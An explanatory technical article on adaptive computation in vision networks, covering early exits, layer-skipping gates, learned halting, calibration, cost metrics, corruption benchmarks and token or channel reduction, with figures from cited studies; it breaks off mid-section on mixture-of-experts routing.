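# Adaptive computation in vision models: how networks vary their work per image, and how to test whether they stay reliable

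## What it means for a vision model to adapt its computation

An image classifier takes a picture and returns a label, such as "dragonfly" or "Persian cat". Most classifiers today are neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer transforms the numbers it receives from the layer before, and the last one scores every possible label. In a static network, the usual design, every picture goes through the whole stack, so a banana on a white table takes exactly as much arithmetic as an animal half hidden in undergrowth. An adaptive network, which much of the literature calls a dynamic network, uses different parts of itself, or a different amount of computation, for different inputs.

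Adapting computation to each image is useful because many images don't seem to need every layer of a network. Teerapittayanon, McDanel and Kung (2017), in *BranchyNet*, added small classifiers partway up three well-known networks and let an image exit at the first one that gave a confident answer. On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, 94 percent of images exited at the first added classifier and accuracy held steady. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, 66 percent exited an eight-layer network (AlexNet) at the first added classifier, and 41 percent exited a 110-layer one (ResNet-110) there. The ResNet ran 1.9 times as fast, but its accuracy fell from 80.7 to 79.2 percent. Digits are among the easiest images to classify, and these networks are old. But *UniExit* (2026), which describes a system for running early-exit networks on small devices, still starts from the premise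 that shallow features are enough to recognise some images.

An exit is a classifier placed partway through a network's layers. An early-exit network has several exits and a rule for choosing among them. The full model is the adaptive network run to its last layer with nothing skipped.

*Computation-efficient Deep Learning for Computer Vision* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2023) covers adaptive networks alongside other ways to make a network more efficient, including leaner static designs, compression (removing weights or storing them at lower precision) and tuning for particular hardware. Compression reduces the work equally for every image. An adaptive network may be slightly larger than the static one it replaces because of its added exits or decision modules, so it reduces total work only if enough images take a route that needs less computation.

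### What can vary, and what makes the choice

A vision model can adapt its computation to each image in three ways. It can vary its depth by stopping at an early exit or skipping some layers. It can vary its width by running every layer but using only some of the layer's channels, which are the parallel feature maps it computes. It can also do less work on some regions of the image. In a vision transformer, which cuts the image into patches and represents each patch as a vector (a token), this usually means token reduction, in which the network drops or merges tokens as the image passes through.

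This division roughly follows *Dynamic Neural Networks*, the survey by Han, Huang and colleagues (2021) that gave the field much of its vocabulary. Their survey adds routing, where an image takes one of many possible paths through a larger network, and treats video separately. *A Survey on Dynamic Neural Networks*, by Montello, Güldenring and colleagues (2025), instead classifies methods by whether the output, the computation path or the input is adaptive. This groups layer skipping with routing rather than with early exits. Depth, width and region are more useful categories for someone building a network, because they identify the part to change.

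Adaptive networks mostly use a confidence test or a gate to choose which computation to run. In a confidence test, an exit produces an answer, and the network stops if the confidence in that answer exceeds a threshold. A gate is a small module that takes intermediate features as input and outputs a yes or no for a layer, channel, region or token. A variant of the gate, the policy network, processes the image once at the start and determines all the skips then.

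Confidence tests are easy to add. Han and colleagues note that they generally need no special training and that engineers usually tune the threshold on a validation set. But they require a prediction whose confidence can be measured, so they suit exits best. A gate can sit anywhere in the network, but it is harder to train because its yes-or-no output doesn't provide a useful gradient, and without a penalty on computation the network tends to switch everything on. Token reduction often uses neither mechanism and instead ranks tokens by attention weights or by their similarity to one another.

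### Where the idea came from

The idea is older than deep learning. Paul Viola and Michael Jones's face detector, published in full in 2004, was a cascade. Simple classifiers discarded the regions of a picture that clearly held no face, and more complex ones examined the rest. Later cascades chained whole neural networks, but each network had to process a hard image from scratch. Graves (2016), in *Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, moved the decision about how much to compute inside a single network. A recurrent network reads a sequence step by step, reusing the same weights, and Graves let it repeat its computation at each step. After every repetition a "halting unit" outputs a number between 0 and 1, and repetition stops once the numbers add up to 0.99. Training adds a penalty per repetition to the loss, because otherwise the network would repeat as many times as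 it could. On one artificial task, deciding whether a string holds an odd number of ones, error fell from almost 40 percent to under 5 percent when the penalty was low. On Wikipedia text the gain was small. The network's behaviour also depended heavily on the size of the penalty, which Graves had no obvious way to choose. BranchyNet then trained early exits together with the image classifier, and Huang, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Multi-Scale Dense Networks for Resource Efficient Image Classification*, designed an architecture around its exits. By 2021 there was enough work for Han and colleagues to survey, and Montello and colleagues later reviewed 163 publications dating up to September 2025, 65 of them on early exits.

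Fojo, Campos and Giró-i-Nieto (2018), in *Comparing Fixed and Adaptive Computation Time for Recurrent Neural Networks*, gave a recurrent network the same number of repetitions for every input and matched Graves's adaptive method on the tasks they studied. The benefit of Graves's method on those tasks may therefore have come mostly from the extra computation, rather than from adapting it to each input. The same doubt applies to any adaptive vision model that nobody has compared with a static network using the same amount of computation.

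### Three cases that are easy to confuse

Authors use "dynamic" for at least three arrangements, and they carry different risks.

In an early-exit network with a fixed threshold, the amount of computation depends on the input. The network does less work for an easy image than for a hard one, and nobody knows how much a particular image will need until the network has processed it.

In a mixture of experts, the input determines which parts of the network run, but the amount of computation stays the same. A layer holds many parallel blocks ("experts"), and a router typically sends each input to a fixed number of them. *The Efficiency Misnomer* (Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues, 2021) describes the appeal of this design, which is that the parameter count can grow while the computation stays small and constant. Some token reduction works similarly. ToMe, a token-merging method from 2023, merges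 a set number of tokens in each block so that all the images in a batch keep the same shape. The image determines only which tokens merge. In Montello and colleagues' table of well-known methods, ToMe's computation did not vary between images, while BlockDrop, which skips layers of a ResNet, averaged 12.5 billion operations with a standard deviation of 0.43 billion.

In the third arrangement, the amount of computation doesn't depend on the image. A user or device sets a budget, and the network runs a smaller or larger version of itself on every image. *Dynamic Parameterization Is Not Dynamic Inference* (2026) lists DynaBERT, a language model with subnetworks of adjustable width and depth, as an example next to early-exit models. Such a network is flexible, but under a given budget it is static. A network that recomputes some of its weights for each image but still runs every layer is also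 static. The same paper sets a sensible standard of proof for this whole family of methods, requiring claims to include the depth actually executed, operation counts or measured speed, not just accuracy.

Real systems combine these kinds of adaptation. Huang and colleagues consider a batch of images whose total computation is set from outside but divided according to how hard each image is. *Hierarchical adaptive control for real-time dynamic inference at the edge* (2026) describes a cascade that enables and disables whole models as outside conditions change. The stated reason is that adjusting a threshold does not necessarily keep the worst-case delay within a hard limit on unseen data.

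What to test depends on whether the input changes how much computation a model does or only which computation it does. If the amount varies, a change in the images can change it, and an attacker can try to increase it. If only the selection varies, the number of operations stays fixed, and the concern is that the model will select badly.

### Confidence and calibration

Confidence has a precise meaning here. The last layer of a classifier, or of an exit, produces one raw score z for each class, and the softmax function turns the scores into positive numbers that sum to 1:

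p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

The softmax confidence is the largest of the softmax outputs. With three classes and scores of 4, 2 and 1, the outputs are 0.84, 0.11 and 0.04, so the confidence is 0.84. The network would exit at this point if the threshold were 0.8 but continue if it were 0.9. BranchyNet used entropy instead, which takes all the outputs into account and is low when one class dominates.

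Nothing in that formula makes 0.84 a true probability of being right. Calibration is the agreement between a model's stated confidence and how often it is right. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, put it this way: of 100 predictions made at a confidence of 0.8, 80 should be correct. To measure the failure, they sort n predictions into M bins by confidence and compute the expected calibration error (ECE):

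ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / n) × |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of predictions in bin m, acc is the share of them that are correct, and conf is their average confidence.

ECE averages the gap between confidence and accuracy over all predictions, so it can hide a larger gap among the confident predictions that trigger an early exit. Suppose 600 of 1,000 predictions have an average confidence of 0.95 and an accuracy of 0.85, while the other 400 have 0.65 for both. The ECE is 0.06, but if only the first 600 clear an exit threshold of 0.9, the gap among the images that exit is 0.10. Sorting predictions into bins also underestimates the true calibration error, as *Verified Uncertainty Calibration* (2019) proves.

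In 2017, Guo and colleagues found that deeper and wider networks were more accurate but worse calibrated, with the average confidence of a 110-layer ResNet well above its accuracy. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2021) reports, however, that some newer families of network are both highly accurate and well calibrated on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. A network that is well calibrated at its last layer may still be poorly calibrated at an earlier exit, so each exit needs its own measurement.

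### Units of cost

FLOPs are floating-point operations, the individual multiplications and additions that a network performs on one input. MACs are multiply-accumulate operations, each of which counts a multiplication and the addition that follows it as one. A network's FLOP count is about twice its MAC count, because multiplying two lists of n numbers together and summing the results takes n multiplications and n − 1 additions, which is 2n − 1 FLOPs but only n MACs. *Dissecting FLOPs along input dimensions for GreenAI cost estimations* (2021) points out that some authors count MACs but call them FLOPs, so an apparent halving of operations between two papers may only reflect a change of unit.

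Latency is the time a model takes to process an input or a batch, and throughput is the number of inputs it processes per second. In an example from Dehghani and colleagues, a batch of 100 images takes one second, so throughput is 100 images per second but latency is one second. Latency is what matters when a car has to brake. Operation counts are useful for comparison because they do not depend on the hardware, but they don't reliably predict measured latency or throughput.

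### Average cost depends on the images

A static network has one cost per image. An early-exit network has an average, and *RAViT* (2026), which adds exits to a vision transformer, computes it in the natural way, by weighting the cost of reaching each exit by the number of images that stop there:

mean cost = Σ_i (S_i / S_tot) × F_i

S_i is the number of images that stop at exit i, S_tot is the total, and F_i is the cost up to that exit.

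A network might have three exits that use 0.3, 0.6 and 1.0 of the full model's computation. If 50 percent of the images in the developer's test set stop at the first exit, 30 percent at the second and 20 percent at the last, the mean computation per image is 0.5 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.2 × 1.0 = 0.53 of the full model's. The developer would report a 47 percent reduction.

Moving the camera outdoors in winter causes a distribution shift, a difference between the images a model was trained and tuned on and those it receives in use. Fewer images clear the first threshold, and the shares become 20, 30 and 50 percent. The mean computation per image is now 0.2 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 1.0 = 0.74. The network does 40 percent more work per image, although its weights and thresholds have not changed. A device with only slightly more capacity than the original mean required would fall behind.

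Average computation can also fall, and that may be worse. If the exits still assign high confidence to wrong answers, the shares of images leaving at each exit might become 70, 20 and 10 percent, and the mean computation 0.43. A dashboard that tracks only computation would show this as an improvement. Average computation depends on both the network and the data, so it means little without the accuracy on the same images. Montello and colleagues propose reporting the standard deviation beside the mean, along with a static baseline. The standard deviation can show that a network adapts at all, but it would not reveal the winter problem, because it is 0.27 before the shift and 0.28 after.

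### Standard tests for shifted images

To see such changes before deployment, researchers use public collections of shifted images. The most common is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They took the ImageNet validation photographs and damaged them by algorithm in 15 ways, in four groups:

| Group | Corruption types |
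|---|---|
| Noise | Gaussian, shot, impulse |
| Blur | defocus, frosted glass, motion, zoom |
| Weather | snow, frost, fog, brightness |
| Digital | contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation, JPEG compression |

Each corruption type comes at severities 1 to 5, which makes 75 versions of the test set. CIFAR-10-C does the same for CIFAR-10. Each group also has one spare corruption, so some papers mention 19 types.

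The usual summary score is the mean corruption error. For each corruption type, the model's error, summed over the five severities, is divided by AlexNet's, and the score is the average of the 15 ratios. ResNet-50, a 50-layer network, made 55 percent as many mistakes as AlexNet on clean images, but its mean corruption error was 77 percent, so it lost much of its advantage. The score measures only errors, so for an adaptive network, a tester also has to record where the network stops processing each image at each severity.

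The same severity level can affect accuracy differently depending on the corruption. In *SwordBench* (2026), the accuracy of CLIP, a model trained on images paired with text, drops visibly from severity 3 under Gaussian noise but only from severity 4 under shot noise. The benchmark omits severity 5 because the damage often hides the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich discourage training on the corruptions, since the purpose is to test a model on damage it has not seen. Tuning exit thresholds on corrupted images would also defeat that purpose.

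Four other collections use real or drawn images instead of artificially damaged ones. ImageNet-V2, from *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019), is a new test set built by ImageNet's original procedure, yet accuracy on it fell by 11 to 14 percent. ImageNet-R, from *The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020), holds 30,000 artistic renditions of objects from 200 ImageNet classes. ImageNet-Sketch, from *Learning Robust Global Representations by Penalizing Local Predictive Power* (2019), contains sketch-like images that match the ImageNet validation set in categories and scale. ImageNet-A, from *Natural Adversarial Examples* (2019), holds 7,500 unaltered photographs chosen because ResNet-50 got them wrong.

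Testing on ImageNet-A calls for some care because an adaptive network built on ResNet-50 starts at a disadvantage. The images were selected partly because ResNet-50 misclassified them. They are hard for other networks too. DenseNet-121, which was not used in the selection, classified about 2 percent of them correctly, while Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that their graduate students would classify about 90 percent correctly.

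## Varying depth: early exits and skipped layers

An early-exit network saves work only if its early exits are accurate enough to use. Much of the research on these networks has gone into improving the early exits without making the last one less accurate.

### Building an early-exit network

The builder usually starts from an existing network, called the backbone, and attaches exits to some of its layers. Teerapittayanon and colleagues put the first exit directly after the first layer for handwritten digits, recommend a later position for harder images, and space any further exits evenly. In *Shallow-Deep Networks*, Kaya, Hong and Dumitras (2018) instead position six exits by computation, at the layers closest to 15, 30, 45, 60, 75 and 90 percent of the backbone's operations, so an image that stops at the second exit has used about 30 percent of the full computation.

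An exit must convert a layer's stack of feature maps into one score per class. BranchyNet's exits had one to three convolutional layers followed by a fully connected layer, in which every input feeds every output. Kaya and colleagues shrank each feature map to at most 4 by 4 numbers and then applied a single fully connected layer. Without this shrinking, the exits made the network up to 18 times as large. Even with it, MobileNet, a small network, grew from 3.4 to 11.2 million parameters on Tiny ImageNet (small photographs in 200 classes), although its operation count per image stayed at 3.0 billion. On a device with little memory, the extra parameters may matter more than the operation count.

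To train all the exits together, the builder minimises a weighted sum of their losses:

L = Σ_n w_n × L_n

L_n is the loss at exit n, usually the cross-entropy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the exit assigns to the correct class. If the first exit gives the correct class a probability of 0.5 and the last exit gives it 0.9, their losses are 0.69 and 0.11. With equal weights, training then changes the shared early layers mostly to reduce the first exit's loss.

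Researchers have disagreed about how much weight to give each exit during training. Teerapittayanon and colleagues gained 1 percent in accuracy on a two-exit AlexNet by weighting the first exit at 1.0 and the last at 0.3. Huang and colleagues found that equal weights worked well. Kaya and colleagues start every early exit at 0.01 and raise its weight during training until it equals the fraction of the network's computation needed to reach that exit, so the earliest exits count least. In *How to Train Your Multi-Exit Model?*, Kubaty, Wójcik and colleagues (2025) tested several such schemes on a ResNet-50. When they trained all parts of the network together, weights that increased with depth lowered accuracy by 1.7 points at a quarter of the backbone's computation and raised it by 1.06 points at the full amount. Weights that decreased with depth raised accuracy by 0.6 points at a quarter and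 didn't change it at the full amount. The choice of weights mostly shifts accuracy from one computational budget to another, so builders should choose weights for the budget they expect to use.

### Why exits disturb an ordinary network

In 2017, Huang and colleagues measured how an early exit affects the final classifier by adding a single exit at one of six positions in networks trained on CIFAR-100, a dataset of small photographs in 100 classes. In a ResNet, the exit reduced the final classifier's accuracy by up to 7 percent, and earlier exits caused larger losses. They attribute this to early layers producing features that suit the nearby exit and discarding information that later layers need. A DenseNet lost much less accuracy because each layer receives the outputs of all earlier layers, so later layers can bypass features that the exit has distorted.

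They also found that early layers lack coarse features. A conventional image network starts with high-resolution feature maps that respond to fine detail, then shrinks them in deeper layers so that each remaining value summarises a larger part of the picture. Classifying a whole image requires these coarse features. In the ResNet, exit accuracy rose in steps, with large increases just after the layers that shrink the maps.

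Their Multi-Scale Dense Network (MSDNet) addresses both problems. Every layer computes feature maps at several resolutions, the exits use only the coarsest ones, and dense connections let later layers recover information that earlier layers dropped. On ImageNet, with an average budget of 1.7 billion operations per image, MSDNet reached about 75 percent accuracy, about 6 points higher than a ResNet with the same budget. At very small budgets on CIFAR-100, a sequence of separate networks did about as well, because its first small network doesn't also have to compute features for later exits.

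### Adding exits to a trained network

Using MSDNet means adopting a new architecture, but many builders already have a trained network that they want to speed up. Kaya and colleagues freeze such a network's weights and train only the exits, which is quick and leaves the final layer's predictions unchanged.

The frozen layers, however, were not trained to support early answers. On Tiny ImageNet, a wide ResNet had 60.3 percent accuracy, but its best early exit reached only 54.6 percent when the exits were trained with the network frozen. When Kaya and colleagues instead trained the same design and its exits together from scratch, the best early exit reached 62.2 percent, above the original network. With confidence-based stopping, their networks cut average computation by more than half on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and by more than a quarter on Tiny ImageNet, without losing accuracy.

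This seems to contradict Huang and colleagues, who found that exits harm an ordinary ResNet. Huang and colleagues weighted the exits equally in the loss in that experiment, while Kaya and colleagues gave the early exits less weight, which may explain part of the difference. But neither group compared training methods across many architectures.

### Joint, frozen and staged training

Kubaty and colleagues compared three ways to train a network with early exits in 2025. Joint training trains the backbone and exits together from the start. Frozen training, which they call disjoint, trains the backbone first, then keeps it fixed while training the exits. Staged training, which they call mixed, trains the backbone first, then the whole network, including the exits. The table gives accuracy in percent, averaged over three runs, at four average budgets, each expressed as a share of the backbone's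 computation.

| Network and data | Training | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, Tiny ImageNet | Frozen | 38.5 | 49.3 | 60.5 | 65.7 |
| | Joint | 53.0 | 62.2 | 65.1 | 65.0 |
| | Staged | 52.9 | 63.3 | 67.2 | 67.2 |
| ViT-S (a small vision transformer), ImageNet | Frozen | 10.2 | 33.9 | 68.0 | 78.4 |
| | Joint | 50.1 | 74.0 | 76.4 | 76.4 |
| | Staged | 49.5 | 75.2 | 78.3 | 78.3 |

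Frozen training performs poorly at small budgets, especially for the transformer. Joint training does well at the smallest budget but loses about 2 points at full computation on the transformer. Staged training loses almost nothing at either the smallest budget or full computation. With staged training, the transformer can save a quarter of its computation with no measurable loss, or half with a loss of about 3 points.

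To explain the pattern, Kubaty and colleagues compared the direction of each exit's gradient with that of the total gradient. The exits in the middle of the network had the most influence on the shared layers in joint training, while the deepest exits had the most in staged training, so staged training produces a network close to an ordinary trained one. Staged training also converged sooner than joint training on the ResNet-50, taking an average of 1,166 epochs (passes through the training data) compared with 1,610, while frozen training took 523.

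The best exit design also depends on how the network is trained. With a frozen backbone, replacing a one-layer exit with a larger two-layer one raised a small transformer's accuracy by up to 7.6 points at the quarter budget. With staged training, the larger exit raised accuracy slightly at that budget and lowered it at the others. Anyone copying an exit design from a paper should check how the network was trained.

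Frozen training still makes sense if several tasks share the backbone, or if the final answer must not change. It can also be more accurate at full computation. When Kubaty and colleagues took a larger transformer already trained on ImageNet and adapted it to CIFAR-100, the frozen version reached 89.95 percent accuracy at full computation and the staged version 88.23 percent. At 35 percent of the computation, the frozen version reached 28.5 percent and the staged version 73.4 percent.

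Staged training isn't entirely new. Teerapittayanon and colleagues initialised BranchyNet with trained weights, then trained the backbone and exits together. They reported that starting from trained rather than random weights added several percent to accuracy. Kubaty and colleagues nevertheless list BranchyNet among the methods that freeze the backbone.

### Later exits receive a different set of images

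In all three regimes, the usual loss averages over the whole training set at every exit. In use, however, each later exit receives only the images that all earlier exits passed on. These images are harder, and some classes are much more common among them.

Aperstein and Apartsin (2025), in *CalexNet*, measured the difference with three exits on a frozen ResNet-18, using CIFAR-100's coarse labels, which group its 100 classes into 20. At one setting of the exit rule, 10,000 test images moved through the network as follows.

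| Classifier | Images that reach it | Share in the three commonest classes |
|---|---|---|
| First exit | 10,000 | 15.0% |
| Second exit | 6,289 | 21.5% |
| Third exit | 3,992 | 24.4% |
| Final classifier | 648 | 31.5% |

Images of trees and vehicles tended to leave at early exits, while images from classes with more varied appearances tended to continue to later ones. Later exits therefore receive a different mix of images in use than the full validation set contains, which also affects the choice of thresholds. If a builder checks the third exit on every validation image, the easy images that would have left earlier make it look more reliable than it is.

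CalexNet's remedy is to train each exit mostly on the images it is likely to receive. For exit l + 1, each training image gets the weight

w = Π_k (1 − R_k), for k = 1 to l

where R_k is the confidence at exit k. An image with a confidence of 0.9 at the first exit and 0.5 at the second has a weight of 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05 when the third exit trains. Simply deleting the images that would have left can shrink the training set to about a tenth, which is why Aperstein and Apartsin reduce their weight instead. They also set the thresholds on the validation images that actually reach each exit. A separate change, distillation, trains each exit to reproduce the full model's probabilities for all the classes rather than only its top answer.

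Most of the benefit came from distillation. With 40 percent of the computation saved, the basic version lost 6.1 points of accuracy relative to the backbone. Matching the training and validation images to those in use, without distillation, increased the loss to 7.3 points. Distillation alone reduced it to 4.9, and the two together reduced it to 4.2. With 60 percent saved, distillation alone lost 12.6 points and the combination lost 12.4, a difference well within the variation between training runs. Aperstein and Apartsin ran only the combined version more than once. The shift between exits is easy to measure, but there is little evidence yet that reweighting the training images corrects much of it.

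### Skipping layers instead of stopping

An early exit discards every layer after the stopping point. A network can instead skip a layer in the middle and still run later ones, and residual networks make this easy. Each block in a ResNet adds its result to its own input, so the builder can put a gate in front of the addition:

x_l = x_(l−1) + z(x_(l−1)) × F_l(x_(l−1))

F_l is the block's computation and z is the gate's output, either 0 or 1. When z is 0, the input passes through unchanged and the network doesn't compute F_l. Removing almost any single block from a trained ResNet does little harm, but errors increase as more blocks are removed, so removing the same blocks for every image soon lowers accuracy.

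The gate has to use little computation. In *SkipNet*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2017) tried convolutional gates that needed 12.5 or 19 percent of the computation of the block they controlled. A small recurrent gate, shared between blocks and able to use its earlier decisions, needed 0.04 percent and gave better results.

A gate that outputs only 0 or 1 lacks a useful gradient because a tiny change to its weights usually leaves the output unchanged. During training, Wang and colleagues round the gate's output on the forward pass, when the network makes its prediction, but compute the gradient as if the rounding had not happened. A 38-layer network trained this way reached 90.8 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10. When they let the gate output any value between 0 and 1 during training and rounded it only afterwards, accuracy was 66.7 percent for about the same computation.

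A second stage then uses reinforcement learning. The gates try random skipping patterns, and training makes a pattern more likely if it keeps the prediction loss low and skips many blocks. Reinforcement learning alone, from a random start, never got past about 10 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, which is chance level for ten classes. The full procedure took 30 to 40 percent longer than ordinary training. The resulting networks used 50 percent less computation on CIFAR-10 and 30 percent less on ImageNet, with accuracy within half a point of the original networks.

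*Convolutional Networks with Adaptive Inference Graphs* (Veit and Belongie, 2017) avoids the second stage by adding noise. The gate computes one score for running the block and one for skipping it, adds a random number from a Gumbel distribution to each, and picks the option with the larger total. With this noise, the chance of picking an option equals its softmax probability, so a gate that scores running at 1 and skipping at 0 runs the block about 73 percent of the time. The forward pass uses this hard choice, and the backward pass replaces it with a smooth softmax. Without noise, the gates quickly settled into always running or always skipping a block, whatever the image.

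To control cost, Veit and Belongie add a penalty:

L_target = Σ_l (z̄_l − t)²

Here z̄_l is the share of images in a training batch for which block l runs, and t is a target such as 0.7. The penalty controls how often each block runs on average, not how many blocks run for a given image, so two images could use different blocks but the same amount of computation. On ImageNet, the resulting networks used 20 percent less computation than ResNet-50 and 33 percent less than ResNet-101, and were more accurate than both.

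Wu, Nagarajan and colleagues (2017), in *BlockDrop*, use a policy network to choose in advance which blocks of a pretrained ResNet will run. Training rewards each choice as follows:

R = 1 − (blocks used / K)² if the answer is correct, and −γ if it is wrong

K is the total number of blocks. The reward for a correct answer is 0.75 with half the blocks and 0 with all of them. A larger γ makes the policy keep more blocks. Training from a random policy failed because K blocks allow 2^K combinations. Wu and colleagues first trained the policy to decide only about the last block, then added the earlier blocks one at a time, and finally trained the ResNet and the policy network together. On ImageNet, the method made a ResNet-101 20 percent faster on average, and up to 36 percent faster on some images, with accuracy unchanged at 76.4 percent.

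Not all of these savings come from adapting to the image. Veit and Belongie's 110-layer network had an error of 5.76 percent on CIFAR-10, compared with 6.61 percent for the plain ResNet. But a static ResNet of the same depth, trained with randomly dropped layers and then run in full, had an error of 5.25 percent, so dropping layers during training improves a network by itself. In Montello and colleagues' table, BlockDrop's computation varied little between images, so most got a similar saving. Wang and colleagues provide better evidence for adaptation. They compared SkipNet with networks that skip blocks at random during both training and use, and SkipNet was much more accurate at the same skipping rates.

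### Learned halting

*Spatially Adaptive Computation Time for Residual Networks* (2016) adapts adaptive computation time, the halting method that Graves devised for recurrent networks, to ResNets. A simple linear model computes a halting score for each residual unit from the unit's averaged features. Once the scores within a group of units add up to 1, the network skips the rest of that group and starts on the next. The spatial version keeps a separate sum for each position in the image, so it can stop processing a patch of sky while it continues processing a bird.

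The output is an average of the results of the units that ran, weighted by their halting scores. Because this average changes smoothly with the scores, training can use ordinary gradients. The penalty on computation, called the ponder cost, is N + R, where N is the number of units that ran and R, the remainder, is 1 minus the sum of all the scores before the last.

With scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.6, the sum passes 1 at the third unit, so N is 3, R is 0.5 and the cost is 3.5. Raising the first score to 0.3 lowers R to 0.4 and the cost to 3.4, so training can use the gradient to reduce the cost. If the second score instead rises towards 0.8 while the first stays at 0.2, the cost falls smoothly towards 3.0. At 0.8, the network stops one unit sooner and the cost jumps down to 2.8. The gradient does not account for such jumps. *Probabilistic Adaptive Computation Time* (2017) plots a discontinuity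 of this kind.

Graves also tried treating the scores as probabilities of stopping and minimising the expected number of steps, but the networks learned to run for many steps while keeping the expected number small. They set the first score just below the threshold, then kept the scores at zero for many more steps before halting. *PonderNet* (2021) returns to probabilities, but its training averages the losses of the answers at each step, weighted by the probability of halting there, so each step's answer has to be good by itself.

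Halting within a group always keeps the first units and drops the last, while gates can drop any of them. SkipNet, which uses gates, was clearly more accurate on ImageNet than the plain and spatial halting methods at similar computation. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the gates' extra flexibility but did not test that explanation separately.

### What changes in a vision transformer

A standard vision transformer keeps the number and length of its tokens the same in every block, so one exit design fits all blocks, unlike in a ResNet. However, early exits lose more accuracy in transformers than in ResNets.

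Patne, Taheri and colleagues (2026), in *DART*, give a recent example. DART computes a difficulty score for each image from its edges, its pixel variance and its fine detail, and it requires more confidence from images with a high score. The loss weights increase with depth. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-18 with DART ran 2.25 times as fast as the static network and fell from 88.3 to 85.4 percent accuracy. A VGG-16 ran 3.33 times as fast and gained a point. The results were much worse on three sizes of LeViT, a family of fast vision transformers:

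| Model | Static accuracy | Accuracy with DART | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| LeViT-128S | 95.8% | 81.7% | 2.53× |
| LeViT-192 | 96.9% | 80.3% | 3.58× |
| LeViT-256 | 97.3% | 86.1% | 3.31× |

The losses run from 11 to almost 17 percentage points. LeViT-192 with DART made about six times as many mistakes as the static version.

In all three models, DART used almost exactly one fifth of the static model's MACs and one fifth of its energy. This uniformity is odd, because the savings should depend on where each image exits. Perhaps nearly every image exited at the same relative depth, or perhaps some of the figures are estimates derived from others. The experiment also tests only this level of saving, so it can't show how LeViT would do at half the computation. The difficulty score is questionable too, because it averaged 0.76 on handwritten digits and 0.85 on CIFAR-10, a small gap between two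 tasks of very different difficulty.

Kubaty and colleagues made a fairer comparison by training both kinds of network on CIFAR-100 with the same methods. With staged training, cutting the compute budget from 100 to 50 percent lowered accuracy by about 2 points for a ResNet-34 and about 6 for a small transformer. Cutting it to 25 percent lowered accuracy by about 14 and 29 points, respectively. Transformers do seem to depend more on their later layers, but the loss is modest if the budget isn't cut too far.

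Patne and colleagues suggest that early transformer layers mostly capture position and structure rather than meaning. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) offers some support. Human annotators labelled 6,600 features from three vision transformers and found colours and lines in the early layers, with objects becoming more prominent later. But convolutional networks show a similar progression, so this can't be the whole explanation.

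Another possible cause is the class token, an extra token that many vision transformers use to collect information for the final answer. It gathers information about the whole image only through repeated rounds of attention to the other tokens. *The Rescue Effect* (2026) reports that an exit reading the class token after block 8 of 12 in CLIP's image transformer reached 21.7 percent accuracy, 37 points below full depth. The proposed remedy is to combine the 196 patch tokens instead. That helps where the class token limits accuracy, but DART's LeViT exits already pool over all the tokens and still lost accuracy.

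The depth a transformer needs also depends on the task. In *Rethinking the Use of Vision Transformers for AI-Generated Image Detection* (2025), classifiers trained to tell generated images from real ones usually worked best on features from before the last layer. A builder can check which depth suits a task with little compute by freezing the backbone, training a small classifier at every block and plotting the accuracies. Staged training could make the exits more accurate than they are on a frozen backbone, but the plot shows where useful information for the task first appears.

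## Varying width, resolution and image tokens

A network can do less work in each layer instead of skipping whole layers. It can compute fewer channels, start from a smaller copy of the image or carry fewer tokens forward.

### Where a transformer's operations go

In each block of a vision transformer, the attention layer turns every token into a query, a key and a value. It compares each token's query with every token's key, converts the scores into weights with a softmax, and gives each token a weighted average of all the values. A two-layer network then processes each token separately. For L blocks, N tokens and a width of D numbers per token, Kriuk and Sobhy (2026), in *When Does Looking Closer Pay Off?*, count the MACs as

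C = L × (12ND² + 2N²D)

The first term covers the linear layers, which multiply each token by matrices of weights. The second covers the attention matrix, which holds one entry for every pair of tokens.

A 224-pixel image cut into 16-pixel patches gives 14 × 14 = 196 tokens. With a width of 384, one block needs 347 million MACs for its linear layers and 30 million for the attention matrix. Halving the tokens to 98 cuts the linear layers' work to half (173 million) and the attention matrix's to a quarter (7 million). The total only falls to 48 percent of the original, because the attention matrix accounts for just 8 percent of the work at 196 tokens. At 1,024 tokens it accounts for 31 percent, and halving the tokens cuts the total to 42 percent.

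Halving the width instead cuts the linear layers' computation to a quarter and the attention matrix's to half, so the 196-token block needs 27 percent of its original computation. But each token represents its part of the image with half as many numbers.

### Channels, heads and experts

The 2023 survey by Wang and colleagues lists channels among the parts of a network that an input can switch on. A typical channel gate averages each incoming feature map to a single number, then passes these numbers through a small linear layer to score each output channel. The network computes only the channels with high scores. A 3 × 3 convolution with 64 input and 64 output channels needs 64 × 64 × 9 = 36,864 MACs at each position. Switching off half of the output channels reduces this to 18,432, or to 9,216 if the previous layer also switched off half of its channels. The number of MACs varies between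 images if the gate keeps every channel that scores above a threshold, but is fixed if it always keeps the 32 highest-scoring channels.

Transformers have a similar unit, the attention head. Each head computes attention on its own slice of the width. In *AdaViT*, Meng, Li and colleagues (2021) put a small decision network before every block except the first to choose, among other things, which heads to use. They tried two ways of switching off half the heads in a 19-block transformer that had 81.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet at 8.5 billion operations. Removing the heads entirely gave 80.3 percent at 5.1 billion. Skipping only their attention matrices, so that each token kept its own value, gave 81.7 percent at 6.9 billion.

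In a vision transformer, a mixture of experts usually replaces the two-layer network in some blocks with several parallel copies of it. The router sends each token to the k experts with the highest scores:

y = Σ g_i × E_i(x), over the k chosen experts

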